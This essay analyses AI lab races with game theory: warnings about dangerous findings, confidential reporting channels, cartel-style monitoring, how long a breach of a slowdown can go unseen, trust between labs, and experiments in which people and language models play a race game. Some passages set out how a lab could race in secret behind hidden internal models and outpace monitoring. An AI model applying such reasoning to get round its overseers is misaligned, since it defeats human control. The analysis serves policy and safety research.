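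In the worked example, labs with such evidence are advanced 70 per cent of the time, and labs without it 10 per cent. "Advanced" means that the lab has passed a milestone but the rival could still catch up. If the rival speeds up, it gains 10 if the lab is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way it loses 3, plus another 3 if the hazard is real, because haste then makes a shared accident more likely. After a warning, the rival therefore speeds up only if it is at least 60 per cent sure that the lab is advanced.

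If every lab with evidence gave a warning, the rival would be 70 per cent sure that a warning came from an advanced lab, and would speed up every time. An advanced lab would lose 3 when the rival sped up and any other lab only 1, so advanced labs have more reason to stay silent. Suppose that giving a warning is worth 4 to a lab, before subtracting this loss and a reporting burden that varies between 0 and 12. If the rival always responded by speeding up, only 8 per cent of advanced labs with evidence would warn, compared with 25 per cent of the others. Only 44 per cent of warnings would then come from advanced labs, and speeding up wouldn't be worthwhile for the rival.

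In equilibrium the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. At that rate, 18 per cent of advanced labs with evidence warn, and 28 per cent of the others do. The rival is then exactly 60 per cent sure that a lab that warns is advanced, and it is indifferent between speeding up and not.

### Rewarding warnings and keeping them confidential

A government that wants more warnings could pay for them. In the example, a warning's protection is worth 0.75 to the lab, and the table shows the effect of adding an outside reward. Without any warnings, the chance of an accident would be 3.6 per cent.

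| Added reward | Advanced labs that warn (%) | Other labs that warn (%) | Warnings after which the rival speeds up (%) | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 11 | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11 | 18 | 38 | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18 | 28 | 61 | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33 | 50 | 100 | +0.077 |

A moderate reward lowers the risk, but a large one raises it, because the extra haste eventually outweighs the extra protection. An official who studied only the published warnings would miss this, because the share that come from advanced labs barely changes, from 60 per cent in the first three rows to 61 per cent in the last. The difference is in how often the rival responds. If there were many rivals with different costs, the share of advanced labs would rise a little with the reward, but Ding shows that the rivals' haste would still limit it.

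In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk when labs get no reward for them, because a lab that would suffer in the accident would give a warning only if the protection outweighed the danger from a faster rival. But publicity is also a reward. OpenAI's chief executive dismissed Anthropic's announcement as "fear-based marketing", and if warnings do attract customers, labs may issue some that make everyone less safe.

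A confidential channel works much better than a larger reward. Suppose labs can also report to defenders without the rival knowing, for the same reward of 3.25, but these reports reach fewer defenders and give two thirds of the protection. An advanced lab loses only 0.25 by choosing this channel. If the rival sped up after more than 8 per cent of public warnings, every advanced lab would report confidentially. The rival would then learn that public warnings came only from less advanced labs and would stop responding to them. So the share of public warnings after which the rival speeds up settles at about 8 per cent, down from 61 per cent. Both types of lab report more often, and the reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points.

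Under the same numbers, requiring labs to publish every dangerous finding would raise the accident risk by 0.2 percentage points, because the rival would speed up each time. Requiring them to send every finding through the confidential channel instead would lower the risk by 0.4 points, provided the channel never leaked.

### What to share, and with whom

These models suggest a test for what labs can safely tell each other during a slowdown. Suppose two labs are nearly level and each believes a decisive step is near. If learning a piece of information about its rival would give a lab more to gain from speeding up, that information should go only to people who can use it without joining the race. Otherwise, the labs can share it with each other.

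Confirmation that a lab stayed below an agreed limit on training is suitable to share with a rival, because it reassures the rival without showing who is ahead. It should be a yes-or-no answer, since the exact amount of computing used would reveal more about the lab's progress. The test scores of an unreleased model are not suitable to share, and neither is a detailed public account of a dangerous capability, although the people who have to defend against that capability still need to know about it.

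Governments are the obvious recipients for information that fails the test. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that they require developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and that they protect employees who report wrongdoing. This keeps sensitive results away from competing labs only if officials can keep them secret. Reporting to governments also works less well between countries. The paper also recommends that governments detect when foreign rivals approach dangerous capabilities, but a government that is racing might respond by telling its own labs to hurry.

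Some slowdowns work only if labs know each other's position. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, for example, the leader waits for the follower, so both need to know who is ahead. An evaluator inside both labs could keep the details confidential and tell each lab only how fast it may go, but a lab that is told to wait learns that it is leading. A common speed limit avoids this problem because every lab gets the same instruction.

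A wide gap can also be worth revealing, because a follower that knows it can't win has less reason to take risks. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the follower gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A follower that wrongly believed it was level with the leader would probably refuse, so the leader may have to prove its lead first.

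## Checking how soon a breach is seen and answered

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep their prices high, and each member can gain by secretly selling for less. Courts won't enforce such an agreement, so the members have to police it themselves. Labs that agreed to a slowdown without a law behind it would also have to police it themselves, because each could gain by secretly speeding up development.

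Stigler (1964) treated policing a cartel as an information problem. A seller rarely sees a rival's discount and notices only that it has lost some customers, which also happens by chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 loses 20. With a fair die, a player would lose at least 20 about 8 per cent of the time, so it is too early to accuse anyone. The player would lose at least 40 rounds out of 100 only 2 per cent of the time, and at least 400 out of 1,000 almost never. Playing more rounds lets the player be surer, but a cheat keeps collecting winnings during those rounds.

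Labs would have the same difficulty. If a rival released a surprisingly good model during a slowdown, other labs would struggle to tell whether the rival had broken the limit or had a good idea.

### How much delay a threat can survive

Suppose two labs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round they get 3 each if both slow and 1 each if both race, and a lab that races alone gets 5. Both follow a *grim trigger* strategy, staying slow until either lab races and then racing forever. The threat works only if there is no known last round. If there were, both labs would race in that round because neither could be punished afterward. Knowing this, they would also race in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

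Let δ be the *discount factor*, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. If the rival sees a breach after one round, a cheat gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Complying is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. If the cheat gets 5 for *k* rounds before the rival responds, the condition becomes

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ^*k*) + δ^*k*, or δ^*k* ≥ 0.5.

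With a delay of six rounds, δ must be at least 0.89. The delay runs from the breach until the rival is racing at full speed, so three rounds to notice the breach and three more to restart a paused project make a delay of six.

A lab that discounts at 10 per cent a year and is sure the game will continue would comply even if its rival took seven years to respond. But labs may expect the game to end sooner, which shortens the delay the agreement can survive. Suppose δ is 0.95, and there is also a 10 per cent chance each round that some outside event, such as a new law, ends the game. The labs then value the next round at 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the longest delay the agreement can survive falls from 13 rounds to 4.

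The threat of punishment fails completely if a lab can cheat and gain a permanent lead before anyone responds. Suppose that after six rounds of secret racing a lab has a lead that nobody can close, and gets 4 a round from then on, even if its rival races. It gets 5 a round during the first six rounds and 4 a round afterwards, both more than the 3 it would get by complying. The lab will cheat however patient it is, because it does better than complying even when it is punished. So how quickly a breach must be seen and answered to keep a slowdown stable depends mainly on how long a lab needs to build a decisive lead. In the step race described earlier, a lab needed only one period.

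### Punishing on weak evidence

These calculations assume that the rival eventually knows for certain who cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members never find this out. They see only the market price, which falls both when someone secretly sells more and when demand is weak. When the price drops below a trigger level, they all compete hard for a fixed time and then return to the agreement.

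The same idea works in the labs' game. Suppose an alarm goes off in 60 per cent of rounds in which one lab is racing and in 10 per cent of rounds in which both are slow. After an alarm, both labs race for a fixed number of rounds and then slow down again. If δ is 0.9, three rounds of racing are not quite enough to deter cheating, but four are. With four, the labs spend an average of 4 in every 14 rounds racing, even though neither ever cheats.

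Every alarm is false, and the labs know it. They still have to respond by racing, because otherwise a lab would gain by cheating. Counting these races, the agreement is worth an average of 2.53 a round to each lab instead of 3. A grim trigger would lower this to 2.05, since the first false alarm would end the slowdown permanently.

Unlike a cartel in an occasional price war, labs might not survive an occasional race, and they would keep the capability they gained in it after they slowed down again. Checks therefore need to be accurate as well as quick. If better inspections reduced false alarms from 10 to 1 per cent of slow rounds, three rounds of racing would be enough to deter cheating, and the labs would race less than 3 per cent of the time.

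### When cheating pays more than usual

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) found in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* that the temptation to undercut a cartel is often greatest when demand is high. A firm that cheats then wins more sales at once but is punished later, when demand may be back to normal. In the labs' game, suppose that racing alone pays 9 instead of 5 in one exceptional round, and that a breach is seen after that round. Cheating in that round gains 6 instead of 2, so the labs need a δ of at least 0.75 instead of 0.5.

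A cartel can respond by lowering its prices during a boom, which leaves members less to gain by undercutting each other. Rotemberg and Saloner find this pattern consistent with the behaviour of American railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s. For labs, the equivalent would be to relax the speed limit whenever the temptation to break it was unusually strong. That could be when a powerful new capability was within reach and a limit mattered most.

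The result depends on the boom being temporary. If labs expect the market to keep growing, a lab that cheats also has more to lose from a future race.

*The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* describes a laboratory experiment that tested both theories. Monitoring strongly affected whether players colluded, but information about demand didn't help them and sometimes made cooperation worse. The players' behaviour looked more like permanent price wars than the temporary ones both theories are known for. If labs behaved the same way, a single false alarm could end a slowdown permanently.

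### The longest lag that pacing survives

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh apply a grim trigger to firms whose capability accumulates. Both firms advance at the speed of safety, and if either breaks from that pace, both race forever. When each firm sees the other's progress immediately, a firm that cheats gains no head start. The threat of a permanent race therefore deters cheating whenever both firms prefer keeping the pace together to racing, provided the hazard is low enough that racing is a credible response.

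They then add a lag between developing a model and deploying it. During the lag, the model is hidden from the firm's rival, earns no money and creates no danger. A firm that starts racing in secret therefore builds a lead before its rival responds. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because both firms are now at full speed.

The worked example again uses profits that grow at a rate of 2 with a firm's own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's. The discount rate is 3, safety advances at half of full speed, and this time the hazard above the safety threshold is a constant 0.9.

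1. Pacing for ever is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit, as before.
2. When the cheat's faster models first reach the market, its rival's models are still improving at half speed. The cheat's profits grow at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. After discounting and hazard, they lose value at a rate of 3 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 2.4.
3. This lasts for the length of the lag, *L*. The rival's models then start improving at full speed as well, the cheat's profits grow at only 1, and their value falls at a rate of 2.9.

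Adding up the value of both periods gives

1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)*e*^(−2.4*L*).

This equals 0.4, the value of pacing, when *L* is about 0.61. The firms pace if the lag is shorter, and each would cheat if it is longer. By the end of a 0.61 lag, a firm that cheats has a lead of about 0.30, which makes its profits 36 per cent higher than in a level race.

The same calculation at other hazards gives the following limits. The value of pacing is always 0.400.

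| Hazard | Value of racing if the rival sees it at once | Value of racing if the rival never sees it | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | No limit |

If the technology is more dangerous, coordination can survive a longer lag between a breach and the response, because the race that cheating would start is more dangerous for the firm that cheats. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, a firm gains nothing by racing even if its rival never finds out. Below 0.5, both firms prefer a race, so no amount of openness keeps development slow.

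These limits are measured in the model's unit of time, which is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. To convert them into years, we have to match one of the model's rates to a real one, and the result depends heavily on which rate we choose. If we match the discount rate to 10 per cent a year, one unit of time is again 30 years, and the longest lag is 18 years at a hazard of 0.9 and between two and three years at 0.6. If we instead assume that racing doubles both labs' profits every year, one unit is about 17 months, and the two limits are about 11 months and 7 weeks. Neither conversion describes a believable AI lab, because the first makes profits grow far too slowly and the second makes the labs so impatient that they value a payoff a year away at only an eighth of one today.

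A modest drop in the danger, from 0.9 to 0.6, cuts the tolerable lag from 0.61 to 0.09, about a seventh of its length, though neither figure is a forecast. A lag that is safe when labs take the danger seriously could be far too long if they are slightly less worried.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their progress before deployment, for instance through an outside evaluator working inside the company. That would shorten the lag without changing when models reach the public. For the grim trigger, the evaluator would only have to report whether a lab had gone faster than agreed.

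### How long labs keep models to themselves

Labs use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. With the 17-month unit, six weeks would be well within the limit at a hazard of 0.9 and only just within it at 0.6. But the true lag is longer, because a breach begins when a lab starts developing a model, before its staff can use it.

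In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An unreleased version of Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. People at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally.

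If labs kept their new models hidden, rivals could no longer learn about a breach from a release. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm earns nothing until deployment, so it would have no reason to hide an AI model forever. But real labs can use a hidden model to do research and write code. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, as calling the model Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said it had raised productivity so much that OpenAI brought some of its plans forward by six months.

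He was talking about products, and an executive has reason to praise his company's model. But OpenAI's research staff were also relying heavily on AI. By mid-August, according to Liberty, they were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. A secret lead that speeds up the next round of research is worth more than the fixed lead in the model, so the tolerable delay in seeing and answering a breach would be shorter.

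Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap in capability to widen as progress speeds up. Patel also expects labs to hold models back for longer, because a release requires safeguards, legal work and agreements with cloud companies, none of which helps build the next model. The essay proposes letting a lab use a model to build its successor only after the public has had access to the model for 90 days. Rivals would then see each model before the lab could use it to build the next one.

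The model also leaves out the danger from unreleased AI models. According to Mills, these caused some of the industry's most serious accidents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lab that raced in secret would therefore face some of the danger before it earned anything from deployment. That would make cheating less attractive to a lab that recognised the danger, and could offset some of the advantage it got from using its unreleased AI model for research.

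Rules in California, New York and the European Union already require developers to report on the risks of using models internally. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on these models transparently. A confidential report to a regulator wouldn't help a rival learn of a breach sooner unless the regulator told the rival whether the lab had complied.

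### Waiting for a rival to stop

Hidden models also make it hard for an honest lab to show that it has stopped. If a lab releases nothing for six months, it may have paused, or it may be building something in secret. Fudenberg and Koh study this problem in *Racing to Ruin*, using a model where a firm that stops can never start again. When one firm stops, the other finds out after a random delay. The news is always true, but a firm that hasn't received any can't tell whether its rival has stopped.

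In their example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. The discount rate is 10 per cent a year, and the hazard is 1 a year while either firm is still developing, so the chance of surviving a year of racing is 37 per cent. If each firm could see the other's actions without delay, both would stop immediately, and each would be worth 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race for ever, each is worth 1.18 times that profit. A firm that stops alone, and whose rival never notices, is worth 0.74 times that profit, because its own capability stands still while the rival takes its customers and keeps the hazard at 1 a year.

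How much a firm gains by stopping first depends on how soon its rival is likely to notice. If the rival takes more than 15 years on average, stopping first is worth less than racing, so endless racing, which makes disaster certain, is an equilibrium. Both firms stopping at once is also an equilibrium, so a long delay doesn't force them to race.

The limit is as long as fifteen years because the danger in the example is extreme. Stopping together is worth so much more than racing that a 1 in 16 chance of the news arriving before a disaster is enough to justify stopping first. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the limit falls to seven years.

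Faster news creates another temptation, which is to wait for the other firm to stop first. If news takes a month to arrive on average, the firm that stops first is worth 9.06 and the one that stops second is worth 9.60, because the second firm keeps advancing until it hears that the first has stopped. Game theorists call this standoff a *war of attrition*. It can't last long here, because each firm loses about 0.6 for every month that both wait, roughly what it hopes to gain by stopping second. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast, firms' expected overshoot of the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

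### Trust and transparency

So far each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. A lab that believed AI was almost harmless would behave the same way. Two rational firms can then coordinate by stopping together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it finds out.

What they do depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is rational. With an average delay of two years, the example has three zones:

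- **Below 9 per cent:** no firm ever stops, because a firm that did would probably be stopping alone.
- **From 9 to 17 per cent:** the firms may stop together on an agreed date, but endless racing is also an equilibrium, since neither will go first.
- **Above 17 per cent:** a firm would go first if it thought its rival was likely to hold out. Two rational firms may still race for ever, but this becomes unlikely as trust grows. If each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other is rational, the probability is at most 4 per cent.

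Faster news can make matters worse at first, then better as it gets faster still. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3 per cent chance that its rival is rational. The table shows the expected value of each plan per unit of current profit. In the first two columns of values, a rational rival stops on the agreed date, and in the third, it stops when it learns that the firm has stopped.

| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Keep racing until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race for ever |
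|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 12 months | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a 30-month delay, stopping on the agreed date is slightly better than waiting for confirmation, so the agreement can hold. With a 12-month delay, a firm does better by racing past the date and stopping only when it hears that its rival has stopped. Both firms reason this way, so neither stops. Stopping first isn't worthwhile either, and the only equilibrium is to race forever. With a 6-month delay, stopping first is slightly better than racing because the firm's rival hears about it soon enough.

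In this example, the agreed date stops working when the average delay falls below 28 months, and going first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 7 months. Better monitoring that cut the average delay from three years to one would therefore destroy the agreement. Even with a delay of 6 months, the probability that two rational firms race for ever could be as high as 90 per cent. With a delay of one month, it could be at most 38 per cent.

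Perfect monitoring can't replace trust entirely. Even if news arrived instantly, a firm in the example would stop first only if it believed there was at least a 4.7 per cent chance that its rival was rational. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, that minimum would rise to 13 per cent, because a firm has less to gain by ending a less dangerous race.

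## Comparing the models with observed races

The models of detection and trust assume that each firm works out its best plan and knows how a rational rival would reason. Experiments can test whether people behave that way in a race, and records from industry and science can show whether professionals do when more is at stake.

### People in an AI race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Each player also earned points that depended on both choices:

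| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so an average race would last nine rounds. When the race ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Only winners and tied players risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, and this was multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

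Suppose that each player must choose one kind of development and stick to it. The expected payoffs are then as follows.

| Maximum risk (%) | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60 | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90 | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At 10 per cent, unsafe development has a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, the players are in an assurance game. At 60 per cent, a player should be safe only if it is at least 68 per cent sure that its rival will be safe, but at 90 per cent it needs to be only 3 per cent sure. People should therefore play much more safely at 90 per cent than at 60.

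The 338 players in the main analysis chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Domingos and Han had planned the comparison between 60 and 90 per cent in advance. They also expected players who took bigger risks in an earlier gambling task to play less safely in the race, but found no such link.

Even the drop from 64 to 56 per cent is uncertain. Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after seeing how the others had played. South Africans made up 69 per cent of that group, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The differences between the groups are not statistically significant in the analysis that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

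The players had good reason to take some risk, because the smallest lead won the whole prize. Suppose a race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent lasts nine rounds and the rival is safe throughout. A player who chooses unsafe development once wins by half a step, with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and raises its expected payoff from 59 to 99. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium once players can vary their choices. Of the four simple strategies that Domingos and Han compared, the only equilibrium at 90 per cent is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. In their simulation, unsafe play almost disappears at that level if successful strategies spread reliably, but real players were much less sensitive to the danger.

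### Copying a rival and falling behind

A rival's last move predicted players' choices better than the level of danger did. In the main analysis, when a player was tied with its rival and had just chosen safe development, its odds of switching to unsafe development were 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development. In the analysis Domingos and Han had planned in advance, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

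The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of unsafe play by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and lost significance when the analysis left out each player's first choice. After a round in which the player had been unsafe and its rival safe, each step of lead went with about a fifth higher odds of unsafe play. Averaged over all situations, players showed no clear tendency to take more risks when they were behind.

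Domingos and Han found these patterns while exploring the data after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment should test them. Copying is the most plausible pattern, since people often copy each other's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. If labs behave the same way, they could quickly copy one lab's breach, but they might also copy a visible slowdown.

### Language models in the same race

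*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in the same game. Each model played against itself, and the researchers compared 60 records per model with those of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 per cent for the three Gemini models.

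The models also differed in how they responded to risk. As the maximum risk rose from 10 to 90 per cent, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of unsafe play fell from 100 to 54 per cent, but GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12 and 15 per cent. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk, which matched the theory more closely than people's choices did. When the researchers sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play, people's records covered all eleven, but most models' records covered only a few.

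Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and expected payoffs 17 per cent of the time. The seven models may have understood more, but choices that look sensible don't prove that they did.

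This study can't show how executives would behave, or even how the companies that made these models would. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly played safe, but that doesn't show that Anthropic would compete carefully. The results would matter more if labs let AI agents decide how fast to develop AI. In that case, the results suggest that the agents' restraint would depend heavily on their instructions.

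### Does effort peak when rivals are level?

Economists have long run laboratory patent races. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) describes an experiment in which 94 people took part in 470 races that closely follow the step race of Fudenberg and colleagues. Players needed 16 points of knowledge to win a prize of 20. In each round they could buy no points, one point for 0.2 or two points for 0.8. If both players bought points, each got an extra one. As in the Fudenberg model, tied players should go at full speed, but a two-point gap should end the contest.

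Average effort, on a scale from 0 to 2, followed the predicted order. In races that started far from the finish, it was 1.65 for players who were level, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers. Players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time.

But followers didn't give up nearly as soon as the theory says they should:

| Gap in points | Followers who stop (%) | Followers at full speed (%) | Leaders at full speed (%) |
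|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 61 | 73 |
| 3 | 33 | 47 | 44 |
| 4 | 53 | 31 | 51 |

The theory predicts 100, 0 and 0 in every row. Followers stopped as predicted about 94 per cent of the time, but only when the gap was five points or more. When the gap was small, continued competition reduced profits. Pairs that started two points apart in the longer races lost 20 per cent of the profit they could have made together, though the theory predicts no loss. Pairs that started level lost 27 per cent, less than the predicted 38. Players came closer to the theory with practice, but labs will not get to repeat the race to advanced AI ten times.

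The evidence is less clear for races with an element of luck. Zizzo (2002) tested the model of Harris and Vickers, in which the leader should invest more than the follower, and found only limited support for it. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a monopoly. Level players invested more as they neared the end, but players in general tended to invest more as they progressed.

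*Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) reports an experiment on races that continue after each prize, which makes them more like AI labs' successive model releases. Players invested most when rivals were close, and in most versions of the game one player ended up with a lasting lead. In theory, small changes to the game should decide whether competition lasts, but they affected players' behavior much less than predicted. Ordinary mistakes in decision-making could mostly explain why investment peaked between close rivals, without assuming a special desire to beat a close rival.

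In an experiment, Aghion and colleagues (2018) varied how hard firms would compete once they had innovated. According to Kassab and Xie's summary, tougher competition made firms that were level invest more and firms that were behind invest less. Overall, the experiments mostly support the prediction that effort peaks when rivals are level. They give much less support to the idea that a small lead ends the race, and their results conflict on whether leaders work harder than close followers.

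### Cooperation that ends near the finish

Most of these experiments gave players no way to agree on a slower race, but Silipo (2005) let them choose between joint and independent research as the race went on. In the underlying theory, firms that cooperate move slowly to save money. Firms that are level in the race cooperate at first, and they continue to the end if they can avoid competing in the market afterwards. If they will compete hard there, they stop cooperating in the last stage. A firm one step ahead usually refuses to cooperate, and a firm further ahead always refuses.

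In 86 laboratory races, players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, and they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the finish. The pattern was less clear-cut than the theory predicted.

This is the closest experiment to a slowdown between labs, and it gives two reasons for caution. Rivals who are level in the race are the most willing to cooperate, but they also have the most reason to race if cooperation fails. An agreement that works for years may also not last until the final stage. However, the players only saved money by going slowly. If the danger had grown towards the finish, they might have had a reason to keep going slowly.

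### Drugs, disk drives and proteins

Outside laboratory experiments, researchers can't choose who is ahead, and they rarely see how hard each firm is trying. In *Racing to Invest*, a 1994 study, Cockburn and Henderson came unusually close to measuring that effort by using internal data on individual research programmes at ten large drug companies. They tested whether firms in winner-take-all contests race to invest. After accounting for the scientific opportunities open to all firms, they found that one firm's investment was only weakly related to another's.

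That is evidence against a simple race in which each firm matches its rivals' spending. It doesn't rule out racing, because firms that foresaw their rivals' plans could have set their budgets years earlier and so shown no later reaction. The contests also may not have been winner-take-all, since a second drug for the same disease can sell well.

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, followed makers of computer disk drives from 1971 to 1988 as they competed to store more data in the same space. Firms behind the leader were the most likely to improve their drives. This fits models in which followers catch up and conflicts with those in which they give up. But Lerner measured improvements rather than effort, and a follower that can copy the leader's work can improve more easily than the leader.

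Unlike the two industry studies, Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* measures care. It examines structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists deposit these structures in a public database that scores their quality by objective measures. Hill and Stein estimated how important each structure looked before anyone had solved it. Structures that looked more important attracted more competing teams, and those teams finished faster and did poorer work.

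To test whether promising structures are just harder to solve well, Hill and Stein looked at scientists in publicly funded consortia, who had less to gain from publishing first. The link between a structure's promise and poor quality was weaker for these scientists, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the poor quality.

The prize in this field is far from winner-take-all. In a separate study, Hill and Stein found that teams who lost a race to publish received only about a fifth fewer citations than the winners. A modest reward for coming first can therefore make people hurry. This is a warning for AI labs, since their market also leaves plenty for whoever comes second. The harm from rushing was much milder than an AI disaster, though, because other scientists can solve a poor structure again.

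### Prediction by prediction

| Prediction | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effort peaks when rivals are level | Mostly supported | Kassab and Xie, and Breitmoser and colleagues, found a peak. Zizzo's results were less clear. |
| A follower gives up once it is slightly behind | Contradicted for small gaps | Most followers kept going when two points behind but stopped when five behind. Trailing disk-drive makers improved the most. |
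| Leaders work harder than close followers | Mixed | True in Kassab and Xie's races, but not in Zizzo's. |
| Racers slow down when the danger to themselves rises | Weakly supported at best | Unsafe play was the same at maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. |
| Racers respond to a rival's last move | Some support | Players in the AI race tended to copy each other, but drug companies' investments were only weakly related. |
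| Level rivals cooperate, then break off near the end | Some support | Silipo's 86 races. |
| Competition to be first reduces care | Supported in one field | Hill and Stein's study of protein structures. |
| More rivals make a race more dangerous | Untested with people | Two language models showed no steady trend from three players to five. |
| Faster detection makes a slowdown easier to keep | Untested in a race | Monitoring affected collusion in a cartel experiment. |
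| A disaster that would hit every racer can stop the race | Untested | None. |

The last row matters most for AI, but none of these settings contains such a disaster. In the AI race experiment, a setback hit only the player who had taken the risk and never affected a player who came second. Players' only reason to fear a reckless rival was that it might win. In the patent races and the industry studies, nobody's speed endangered anyone else's survival.

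A small change to the experiment, in which a single draw decided whether a setback wiped out both players' earnings, would fill part of this gap. In the simple version where players stick to one kind of development, the trust that a player needs in order to be safe would then rise from 68 to 71 per cent at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, and from 3 to 12 per cent at a maximum risk of 90 per cent. A player who stayed safe against an unsafe rival could lose even its 5.4 points, so it would have less to lose by racing too.

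People might still not behave as this calculation predicts. Some might hold back to avoid harming the other player, and others might race sooner because they could no longer protect themselves by staying out. Even that experiment would put only a few pounds at stake, so it would provide little evidence about how the head of a lab would act if everyone's lives were at risk.

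## Learning from carmakers that agreed to delay technology

A race in a laboratory experiment ends within an hour, but real agreements among carmakers and truck makers to hold back technology have lasted for years. American carmakers coordinated their work on pollution controls from the 1950s until 1969. European truck makers did something similar from 1997 to 2011, and German carmakers from 2009 to 2014. The companies had to police these agreements themselves, as AI labs would in a voluntary slowdown.

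### Smog devices in the United States

In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that fumes from cars were a major source of the smog in Los Angeles. The manufacturers decided to work on the problem together through their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, instead of competing. Much of the evidence about what followed comes from a confidential Justice Department memorandum, which a congressman published in the Congressional Record (1971). The department's lawyers wanted to bring criminal charges, so the memorandum gives only the prosecution's side, but it quotes many of the companies' own letters and minutes.

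In 1955 the carmakers agreed to share patents on pollution-control devices royalty-free and to exchange technical data. They later agreed to announce and adopt each new device on the same date. In a 1958 report, a committee of their engineers wrote that "no company should expect to take advantage competitively by being the first".
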